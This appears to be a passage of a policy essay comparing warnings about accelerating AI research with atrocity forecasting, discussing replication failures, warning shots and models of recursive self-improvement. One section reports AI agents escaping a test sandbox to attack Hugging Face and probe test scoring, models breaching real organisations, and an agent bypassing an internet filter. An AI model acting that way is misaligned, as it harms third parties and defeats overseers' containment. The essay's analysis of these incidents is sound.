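Sceptics about acceleration have a more direct objection, which is that the evidence doesn't yet support the warning.

In May 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to a chart from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours. Clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) describes the alarm that followed among forecasters. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he objected that the chart uses a low bar, a 50% success rate, and that being able to do software tasks isn't the same as having broad human abilities. He added that some of the improvement may come from symbolic tools (conventional programs that follow explicit rules) rather than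 from larger models.

Marcus is right that the required success rate matters. When METR set it at 80%, its estimate for the same model was about three hours. His point about tools matters less for acceleration, because a system can speed up research even if it relies on ordinary programs to do so.

In a later post, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus denied that the technology has escaped human control: "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He called the attack on Hugging Face "a drill" that a person at OpenAI had launched and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped. These points bear on whether control is already lost, which is a separate question from whether AI research is getting faster.

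In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems will eventually improve themselves without human help, but he doubts that this would set off an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

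Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, had put the task length for 80% success at around 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times as long. Naam admits that the comparison is inexact because the tasks differ. He also notes that, by Anthropic's figures, its models collaborate on or lead over 90% of R&D tasks but complete none fully autonomously.

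"I could be wrong," he writes, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The most careful version of the doubt comes from economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when an acceleration would sustain itself without growth in outside inputs. Besides the loop in which better AI speeds up research, their basic model has one in which the current level of algorithmic efficiency makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

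*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another:

- *a* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the amount of new improvement.
- *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on the amount of new improvement.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities.

With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.7. Progress would then gradually stop if the outside inputs stopped growing. If AI became much more useful in research and *b* rose to 1.3, the total would be 1.05 and progress would speed up by itself. The values could change over time, so an acceleration could start and later stall.

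To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities using the research group Epoch AI's index. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%. This estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and they stress that both the data and the model are vastly uncertain.

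AI can keep improving quickly with a figure below the threshold, as long as companies keep adding chips and people. The figure means that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to continue without them. But there is ample evidence that the return has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite the same work for their view that the threshold is probably close, though sceptics can also cite it because the estimate is below the threshold.

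The size of the gap also matters. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the return would have to rise by two-thirds, compared with Naam's factor of five to ten. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but someone who accepts the smaller gap has much more reason to prepare.

An acceleration might also be narrower than people fear. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that affect the rest of the economy, and the research abilities could surge without the broader ones. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also questions whether general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research.

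Newer evidence has made the sceptics' position harder to hold. One of Naam's arguments in September 2026, as Noahpinion summarises it, was that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and found an acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. The data are not public and the capability measure is Anthropic's own, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Even if AI helped to cause the acceleration, it might not be enough to sustain itself.

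Naam and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Noahpinion quotes, also disagree about how closely AI research resembles formal mathematics. Naam accepts that AI will become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check answers and generate endless practice. Patel thinks AI research has the same properties. He notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one reportedly solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If Patel is right, 15 minutes could become months rather suddenly, but OpenAI's records are the better guide if research depends more on judgement that nobody can check quickly.

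Even some of the most worried people think the reaction to METR's report has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and calls for more time to prepare. He also worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

### What an uncertain warning can justify

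Sceptics argue that comparing AI acceleration with atrocities gives the warnings a moral urgency that the evidence doesn't support. In their view, mentioning Rwanda suggests that anyone who doubts the forecast is standing by while people die. Someone who thinks the returns to AI research are too low for an intelligence explosion is making an economic claim, which should be answered with economic arguments.

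That complaint about the rhetoric is fair, but it doesn't mean governments should wait for the estimates to settle before acting. An uncertain warning can justify a modest precaution, and the two sides nearly agree on one. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same breakdown, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Naam also wants better data.

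Reporting of this kind would delay few cures, if any, and would help show whether the 9% is rising towards 15%, though companies would have to do the paperwork and protect their secrets. Limits on the pace of research, by contrast, would mean giving up real benefits. The sceptics' doubts count heavily against imposing such limits now, but much less against planning how to impose them.

How much further governments should go depends largely on four differences between the two dangers. A massacre has victims whom a journalist can photograph and name, whereas the people an acceleration might harm are still hypothetical. Forecasters of mass killing can learn from decades of cases, but no intelligence explosion has happened yet. Outsiders can sometimes step in when armed groups kill civilians in one country, but AI companies are both creating the danger and warning about it, and nobody would be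 out of its reach. Finally, an explosion might leave governments much less time to respond.

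## Harm without visible victims

Like a warning about AI acceleration, an atrocity warning that comes early enough to be useful concerns people who are still alive. But people who warn of atrocities can usually name the group under threat, such as the Tutsi in Rwanda or the Rohingya in Burma, and can often cite earlier violence against it, while those who warn about AI acceleration can usually do neither.

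Nobody can name the threatened group because it depends on what the acceleration leads to. If terrorists use advanced AI to make a virus, the victims will be whoever catches it. If a few people use AI to seize power, the victims will be the citizens of one or more countries. If AI systems escape human control, everyone could be a victim. If companies and governments handle the change well, there may be no victims.

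Existing AI systems do have victims. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions high-profile cases in which flattering chatbots led users into psychosis and suicide. But those chatbots would have done the same harm if AI research had been slowing down, so the cases are evidence about products and only weak evidence about acceleration.

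Some atrocity warnings are nearly as abstract as warnings about AI. Victor Okorie, an anthropologist, writes in an essay for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that genocide forecasts are about people with names and addresses whom others are about to murder, but the Early Warning Project's ranking gives only a country and a probability. An official who worries about Chad's place on the list can still ask the embassy who is in danger and get an answer, whereas nobody could answer the same question about an intelligence explosion.

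### Slovic's three obstacles

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, has an influential account of why mass suffering often fails to move people. In another essay for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he points out that governments often do nothing about ongoing abuses. He expects that getting them to act is even harder when there is "no visible harm", only signs that it might come. He describes three obstacles to action that researchers identified by studying responses to ongoing genocides, and thinks they probably weaken early warnings too.

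Psychic numbing is the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. Slovic explains it with graphs that plot the value of protecting lives against the number of lives at risk. If every life counts equally, the line is straight, and a thousand lives are worth a thousand times as much as one. If the deaths threaten to wipe out a whole people, the line should bend upwards, because each further loss brings the group closer to extinction.

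His graphs of how people actually respond look different. In one, the line jumps between zero lives and one, then flattens as each additional life adds less. In the other, it rises and then falls, perhaps nearly to zero, so that people care less about a great many victims than about a few. If the value people felt grew with the square root of the number of lives (a rule invented for illustration), ten thousand lives would feel worth only a hundred times as much as one, and the last of them would add about a two-hundredth of what the first did.

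If an intelligence explosion could kill everyone, the upward-bending line would apply to humanity as a whole, and people's feelings would fall furthest short of the danger. But numbing is a response to large numbers, and a warning of acceleration usually includes no number, so an official who feels nothing about it may simply find it vague.

The evidence for numbing is also weaker than it once looked. In two studies, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people thought an intervention more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk, even though it saved the same number. In a third, respondents said a medical treatment had to save far more lives to deserve the same funding when the disease had more potential victims. Ziano and colleagues later repeated this work with mixed results, according to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value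 of Human Life*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Their three attempts at the first study found the opposite of numbing, which they call sensitization.

In pseudoinefficacy, the warm glow people get from helping someone fades when something draws their attention to others they can't help, and many then don't help even those they could. A warning about AI offers no particular person to help, so there is little glow to lose. Something similar may affect an official who thinks it pointless to restrain her own country's companies because companies elsewhere will carry on. She is wrong to give up on a partial measure if it would prevent some of the harm, but she may be right if foreign rivals would do the same research a month later.

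The prominence effect carries over best, because it doesn't require victims. When values compete, decision-makers tend to favour whichever objective is easiest to defend, even if it isn't the most important. Slovic suggests this explains American reluctance to intervene in Syria. By May 2013, the war had killed some 80,000 people and millions had lost their homes. President Obama called the humanitarian interests "very real and legitimate" but said his "bottom line" had to be "what's in the best interest of America's security".

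With AI, an official can defend keeping a lead over China much more easily than giving up some of it to prevent a harm that may never come. People who warn about acceleration can try to use the effect by presenting acceleration as a threat to national security, but a government that accepts this may decide to race faster. Slovic's explanation is only a proposal, and Obama may have thought that security really was more important or that intervening would fail.

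### The experiments on identifiable victims

Slovic advises people threatened by atrocities to let the world know them as individuals, and advises officials and NGOs to help journalists and filmmakers tell those people's stories. This advice fits the identifiable victim effect, the well-known finding that people do more for a particular person than for a statistic.

The experiments most relevant to AI gave people almost no personal information about the victims. A photograph or a name also tells people something about the victim, and they may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, therefore varied only whether the victims had already been determined. In the laboratory, some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to compensate the losers when they had already been drawn than when they had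 yet to be drawn. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit than when it had yet to choose one.

If that result is right, warnings about AI acceleration are at a disadvantage even compared with atrocity warnings that contain no photographs, because almost nothing yet determines who would suffer from an intelligence explosion. In a massacre, membership of a threatened ethnic group partly determines who the victims would be.

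Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared an appeal that showed a photograph of Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, with one that gave the number of people in need. The appeal with Rokia's photograph drew considerably larger donations. When the researchers taught people about this inconsistency, they gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. People who warn about AI acceleration might get a similar result if they lecture officials about their biases.

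Later tests have mostly not supported the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate the 2007 study and found no support for it. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists their attempt as a failed replication, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of .000 and a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in people's responses that the treatment accounts for, so even the top of the range is only 0.3%.

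In another well-known experiment, from 2005, researchers asked 120 people how much they would contribute to life-saving treatment for one sick child or for eight. Seeing the children's names, ages and pictures increased contributions for the single child but not for the group, and this interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation. A different team later asked 1,835 Americans much the same question, a large enough sample to detect a far smaller effect. Neither the number of children nor the pictures made a detectable difference to how much people said they would give or how distressed or responsible they felt.

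Pooled experiments show little or no effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of .05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The three most statistically powerful studies found correlations close to zero, including one of .004 with 12,802 participants. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same set and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the average correlation fell to .002. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

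Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more than their actions. In several of the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a picture or description of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer provoked more emotion than a plain account of a hospital's work, but less willingness to give.

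People who issue warnings want something closer to policy support than to donations. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in policy support, donations or volunteering. It suggests that individual stories may still work on people who think less analytically, while statistics may work better on donors who want the greatest impact. These differences could explain some of the conflicting results across studies.

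A recent VU Amsterdam preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about charitable giving as a whole. According to *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026), the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. More practical methods held up, such as asking people directly and showing them that their gift would probably push a campaign over its target.

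The failed replications remove much of the experimental support for the idea that warnings about AI fail because they don't show an identifiable victim. But nearly all of this research concerns small, often hypothetical donations from individuals to strangers. A minister deciding whether to send troops or restrict an industry is in a very different position, and a photograph of a victim that millions of voters have seen could still influence her.

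### Visible victims and no response

Wars and massacres are a more direct test, because governments can see the victims and still have to decide what to do. In an essay for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, recalls a panel where another speaker was excited about technology that would soon predict exactly where future conflicts would happen, so that others could respond quickly. Raleigh objects that people already know where conflicts are, and that knowing this doesn't seem to have much effect on whether those conflicts get attention, "let alone a response".

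Raleigh adds that organisations that respond to a warning are rarely trying to prevent the violence. They want to know whether a road will be open, whether an aid programme can continue or how many guards to hire. Syria fits both her account and Slovic's. Obama's government knew about the deaths and could have seen as many photographs as it wanted.

Visible victims therefore don't guarantee action, and authorities seem able to act without them. European authorities closed their airspace in 2010 because of volcanic ash, though the ash had not brought down an airliner, and Norway blocked the sale of Bergen Engines before the sale could do any damage. In both cases, the authorities already had a rule to apply and a specific decision to make.

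Visible suffering might still make a response more likely, but a collection of famous failures can't settle that.

### Warning shots as a substitute for victims

Some people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot instead. Atrocity forecasters often already have similar warnings from earlier, smaller massacres. These don't always help, and in Rwanda they may have led analysts to expect far too few deaths.

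Writers on the forum LessWrong who favour halting the development of more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

- **Likelihood:** the event has to happen in the first place.
- **Timeliness:** it comes while prevention is still possible.
- **Viscerality:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Suddenness:** it happens quickly enough that people don't gradually get used to it.
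- **Unexpectedness:** it surprises the people whose minds it has to change.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it turns them against further AI development instead of making them keener on it.
- **Response availability:** somebody has a suitable policy ready and is well placed to argue for it.

An event can be terrible and still fail several of these. A pandemic that someone created with AI would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. (They still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.) It could also increase demand for AI, since governments would want help with monitoring and vaccines. Armed robots are frightening, but Ukraine presents its own as a way to lose machines instead of soldiers, which makes other armies want them.

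The public attention a cyberattack gets doesn't always match its technical seriousness. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company temporarily shut the pipeline down. The attack caused no physical damage, but drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated, but they cut off electricity for only a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community.

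It is hard to say what a warning shot for acceleration itself would look like. Perhaps a company would announce that people no longer took a direct part in its research. Nobody would doubt that AI was responsible, and the news might be a surprise. But it would hardly be visceral, and the company's investors might welcome it.

*Will there be warning shots?* doubts that people would react even to clear signs. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone saw an AI lie to its creators or try to escape. By August 2025, when the supplement appeared, AI systems had done both in tests, and most people had paid little attention. The incidents were rare, and most took place in contrived laboratory conditions. Each one then made the next seem less remarkable, so by the time a more competent attempt succeeded, such attempts would no longer seem new. The supplement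 calls this habituation the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

People may also react but learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist got past a model's safeguards and made a biological weapon with its help, AI companies could argue that the world needed smarter models, which would be harder to fool. The supplement makes a similar point about COVID-19. Even the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory might have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest virus experiments, but such research continued largely unrestricted.

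It also helps to be able to find the cause of an accident. When the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model behaves badly, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong.

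Near misses can even make people feel safer. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much like the successful one. In later research with Matthew Cronin, they found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened tended to take more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more care.

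### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these ideas. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack that had taken place a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them.

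A brief independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

Other unauthorised actions became public around the same time. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses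 internet curbs*).

The direct victims of the break-ins were organisations, so there was nobody to photograph, and most people's lives went on as before. On the LessWrong criteria, the Hugging Face attack was sudden, early enough for governments to respond, and easy to attribute once OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, but it was much weaker on viscerality. A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota the same month affected something people use every day, but there was no early confirmation that AI had played a part.

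After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, which Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). By the end of September, the White House accord had committed companies to controls against break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure did not prompt that investigation. The other responses can't be attributed to the attack alone, because it came amid other incidents and public warnings from the heads of AI companies.

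Indifference was easier to understand when the escapes happened in laboratories. Once agents had attacked a real company, politicians took an interest, and the smaller incidents that followed still made the news. This reaction counts against the Lemoine effect, though politicians might lose interest if such incidents become common.

The prediction that people would learn the wrong lesson was more accurate, though "wrong" is a little unfair. OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, so it made sense to ask for better containment, and officials could not tell from the attack how fast AI research was moving. The two are connected because a company that automates its research will be running huge numbers of agents with few people watching them. Officials are unlikely to work that out from a break-in, so somebody has to explain it to them.

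People also disagreed about what sort of near miss it was. Marcus, who called it a drill, saw a disaster that didn't happen, while someone who focuses on the 700 agents that joined in without permission is more likely to think one almost happened. Research on near misses suggests that Marcus's reading will make people less careful, though it could still be correct.

### Telling stories and waiting for harm

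The advice to tell individual stories doesn't carry over to AI acceleration. Someone warning about it would have to invent the individuals, and Woocher's work suggests that a detailed scenario makes an event seem more likely than it is. Real stories can also mislead. Okorie cautions that atrocity forecasts based only on victims' accounts may produce many false alarms, while those based only on perpetrators' accounts may miss many real dangers. People already hurt by chatbots deserve attention, but their stories are a reason to make chatbots safer rather than a warning about acceleration.

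Warners probably lose less by giving up stories about individual victims than Slovic's advice implies, because the evidence for the identifiable victim effect has held up poorly. The fundraising methods that did hold up suggest an alternative, although nobody has shown that they work on governments. A warner could ask a particular official for a particular step and show what difference it would make. Even a minister who can't picture the victims of an intelligence explosion can see that her department doesn't know how much research the companies have automated, and that a reporting rule would make them disclose it.

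Waiting until the public can see the harm is a mistake with both dangers. With atrocities, the killing will have begun by then and will be harder to stop. With AI, the harm may appear too late to prevent, or people may never trace it to AI. They may also see a different kind of harm, as they did in July 2026, and demand protection only against that.

Warners can still prepare to use an incident. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The supplement suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. That could work, but the invasion also shows that a shock can lead to a policy that has little to do with the shock. Anyone who hopes to use the next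 break-in to limit AI research should be able to explain how the limit would address the danger.

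## Forecasting an event that has no past cases

An official deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster wants to know how likely it is. Forecasters of mass killing can estimate this for every country and check two years later how accurate their estimates were. Nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion, although forecasters can test some of the assumptions that lead people to expect one.

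### How past killings become a ranking

The Early Warning Project asks which countries today look most like those where a mass killing began within the next year or two. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* describes how it gets from that question to a ranking:

1. List past mass killings, going back to 1960 for those by states and to 1989 for those by other armed groups.
2. Collect public data on characteristics of countries that might be linked to mass killing.
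3. Run several statistical algorithms on the data up to 2015 to find patterns.
4. Test the results on other data, and choose the algorithm that forecasts best and is still reasonably easy to interpret.
5. Apply it to the latest data on each country to estimate the chance of a new mass killing in the next two years.

The algorithm that won is a logistic regression. It multiplies each characteristic of a country by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

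*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as infant mortality or a recent coup attempt, and each *b* is a weight that the algorithm estimates from past data. A country with a total of −4 has a risk of 1.8%. If a coup attempt added 1 to its total (an invented weight), the risk would rise to 4.7%.

An algorithm given more than 30 characteristics and few killings can easily base its forecasts on coincidences. The project therefore uses elastic-net regularisation, which shrinks the weights and drops characteristics that add little to the forecast.

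The weights don't show what causes mass killing. Countries that haven't accepted a protocol to the UN covenant on civil and political rights come out as riskier, but the Early Warning Project points out that getting a government to sign wouldn't necessarily prevent a mass killing. Officials can use the ranking to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to decide what to do there.

The 2025–26 edition of the Early Warning Project's ranking covers 168 countries. India comes after Burma/Myanmar, Chad and Sudan, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, as The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported. It ranks highest among the countries that don't already have large-scale violence. Russia, Turkey and China are also in the top 30. All the estimates rely on data from 2024, so they don't reflect events in 2025.

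The project counts a mass killing as "new" if its perpetrators or group of victims differ from those of killings already under way. Burma had three mass killings under way at the end of 2023, and its ranking reflects the risk of another. The project leaves out killings across borders, such as those by Russian forces in Ukraine, because it can't forecast them as reliably.

Rankings can jump for technical reasons. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 ranking although its data had hardly changed, and the project attributed the rise to minor changes in the model. A year later South Sudan was no longer in the top 30. An official who had sent a team there because of the ranking could reasonably have felt misled, even though South Sudan had serious violence throughout.

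### How often the ranking is right

New mass killings begin in only about 1% of countries each year, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right about 99% of the time but useless. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* therefore uses measures other than the percentage of correct forecasts. For this analysis, the project generated the forecasts its 2020 model would have made each year since 1994.

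Of the 33 new mass killings in that period, 21 (64%) began in countries in the top 30. In three of the other twelve cases, including Syria in 2011, missing data had prevented the model from producing a forecast. The average risk estimate was 8% for countries where a killing followed within two years and 3% for the rest. In a randomly chosen pair of cases, one followed by a killing and one not, the model gives the first a higher risk about 85% of the time.

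The model is much worse at avoiding false alarms. If "high risk" means an estimate of 4% or more, the model flags 71% of the killings but also produces about twenty false alarms for each one. Sierra Leone's estimated risk stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003 and reached 25%, but no new mass killing began there.

A list can be useful even when most of its entries are wrong. Suppose that in one year two of 168 countries have a new mass killing, and both are on the list of 30. A country picked at random has a 1.2% chance of being one of the two (2 ÷ 168), while a country picked from the list has a 6.7% chance (2 ÷ 30). Searching the list is more than five times as efficient, even though 28 of its 30 countries have no new killing.

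That example overstates the list's accuracy by assuming it includes every country where a killing occurs. At the project's actual rate of 64%, about 1.3 of the two killings would occur in listed countries, so the chance would be 4.3% for a listed country and 0.5% for an unlisted one.

Testing a model on past events is also easier than forecasting, because its designers already know roughly what happened. By the time of the analysis, the project had counted only three new mass killings since it began forecasting in 2015, and two of the three countries had been in its top 30. This fits the longer record, but three cases are too few to prove much.

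Forecasts of war produce results faster. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, estimates battle deaths up to three years ahead and updates its forecasts every month. It correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, according to PRIO (2025). PRIO is reporting on its own system, and battle deaths differ from mass killings of civilians. Wars also tend to continue, so anyone who reads the news could name several of next year's deadliest countries.

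Forecasting contests can show how much skill forecasters add. Teams at 13 research institutions forecast deaths in armed conflicts for a contest covering July 2024 to June 2025, and the organisers scored them each month as the figures came in. PRIO reported that in February 2025 the organisers' own benchmark model was in the lead. Without the scoring, nobody would have known that it was outperforming more elaborate entries.

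Entrants in the contest had to give probabilities for a range of outcomes. A forecast for a country might average ten deaths next month and still include a small chance of a thousand, which is the outcome a government needs to prepare for. People who ask only for the most likely date of an intelligence explosion similarly risk missing the chance of less likely dates that they may need to prepare for.

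Even with all this data, scoring forecasts depends on judgement. The Early Warning Project did not decide until 2024 that a mass killing had begun in Burkina Faso in 2019. On the volunteer forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 283 people put the chance of a new mass killing in Ethiopia in 2016 at 5% in their final combined forecast. The project ruled that one had occurred that year, but its later analysis dates it to 2015.

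One can score that forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The crowd gets (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, while a forecaster who had said 50% would get 0.25. One bad score doesn't show that the crowd is bad at forecasting, because about one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. To judge the crowd, somebody has to collect many of its 5% forecasts and check whether about 5% of those events happened.

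### No cases to count

There have been no intelligence explosions, so every year in the data has the outcome "no", and a logistic regression fitted to that data will drive the probability towards zero. The model in effect always forecasts "no", and unlike with atrocities, there are no missed cases in the data to show what is wrong with doing so.

Statisticians have rules for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. One of the oldest, due to Laplace, puts the chance of the event in the next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of years without it. The result depends on when one starts counting. Counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 70 years without an intelligence explosion and a 1.4% chance of one next year. Counting from 2023, when AI systems could complete only research tasks lasting seconds, gives 20%.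 Both calculations use the rule correctly, but the data can't show which years are relevant.

It is unclear what would count as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that defining one precisely enough to detect it remains future work, so two people could watch the same year of AI progress and disagree about whether one had begun. The Early Warning Project still has to argue about dates even though it has a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

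There may also be only one case to test forecasts against. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030 a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, the second forecaster will have given it twelve times the probability the first did. That is strong evidence that she understood the matter better, but it will come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe.

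It is still worth giving a probability. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number on It* concedes that the true probabilities of mass killings are "fundamentally unknowable" but argues that numbers are still more useful than vague warnings. This applies to AI too, because a forecaster who says 20% has made a claim that others can dispute. But unlike the estimate for India, her number has no track record to support it.

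### The returns to research effort

Without past cases, people who expect an intelligence explosion have to reason from its mechanism. Much of their argument depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. The model that Chan and colleagues use comes from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast the quality improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better. The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β.

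If β is 1 and the number of researchers never changes, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality. Keeping growth steady then takes more and more researchers, as has happened in many fields of science.

After full automation, the researchers would be AI systems. Better software would make them more numerous or more capable, so the model assumes that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then a constant times *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, and *r* is therefore above 1, each software improvement makes the next one come faster. If *r* is below 1, each improvement helps by less than the difficulty increases, so progress slows.

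The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's study of the history of three subfields of AI research, which found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 31%. If λ were 0.8 instead, each doubling would lower it by about 14%. Researchers could easily be wrong by enough to predict that growth will speed up when it will actually slow down, or the reverse.

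The uncertainty around each estimate is wide. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill seem to have drawn the sensible conclusion in the title of their 2025 work, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

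The estimates may be too high. Computing power and software improved together over the period, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when there is a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when there isn't. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would grow slowly or not at all.

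Other considerations point the other way. Most estimates ignore the improvements developers make to a model after its initial training, which have been important recently. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

Some errors could bias Ho and Whitfill's estimate in either direction. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so the result depends on how broadly one defines the field. They also used the efficiency of training a model, but the number of automated researchers a company could run depends more directly on the efficiency of running a model.

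Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, far below what an explosion would involve, and its mathematics may not hold at such high rates. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite progress within a finite time, which is impossible. Physical limits would eventually bring *r* below 1, and nobody knows how much progress would be possible before then.

Even a perfect estimate of *r* would describe only what would happen after AI systems had taken over all of the research. It wouldn't be a forecast like the figure for India, because it leaves open whether and when that will happen.

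### Whether computing power would stop the loop

The calculation with *r* also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Human researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and so would AI systems doing research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu, examines this constraint. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, the answer is yes if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

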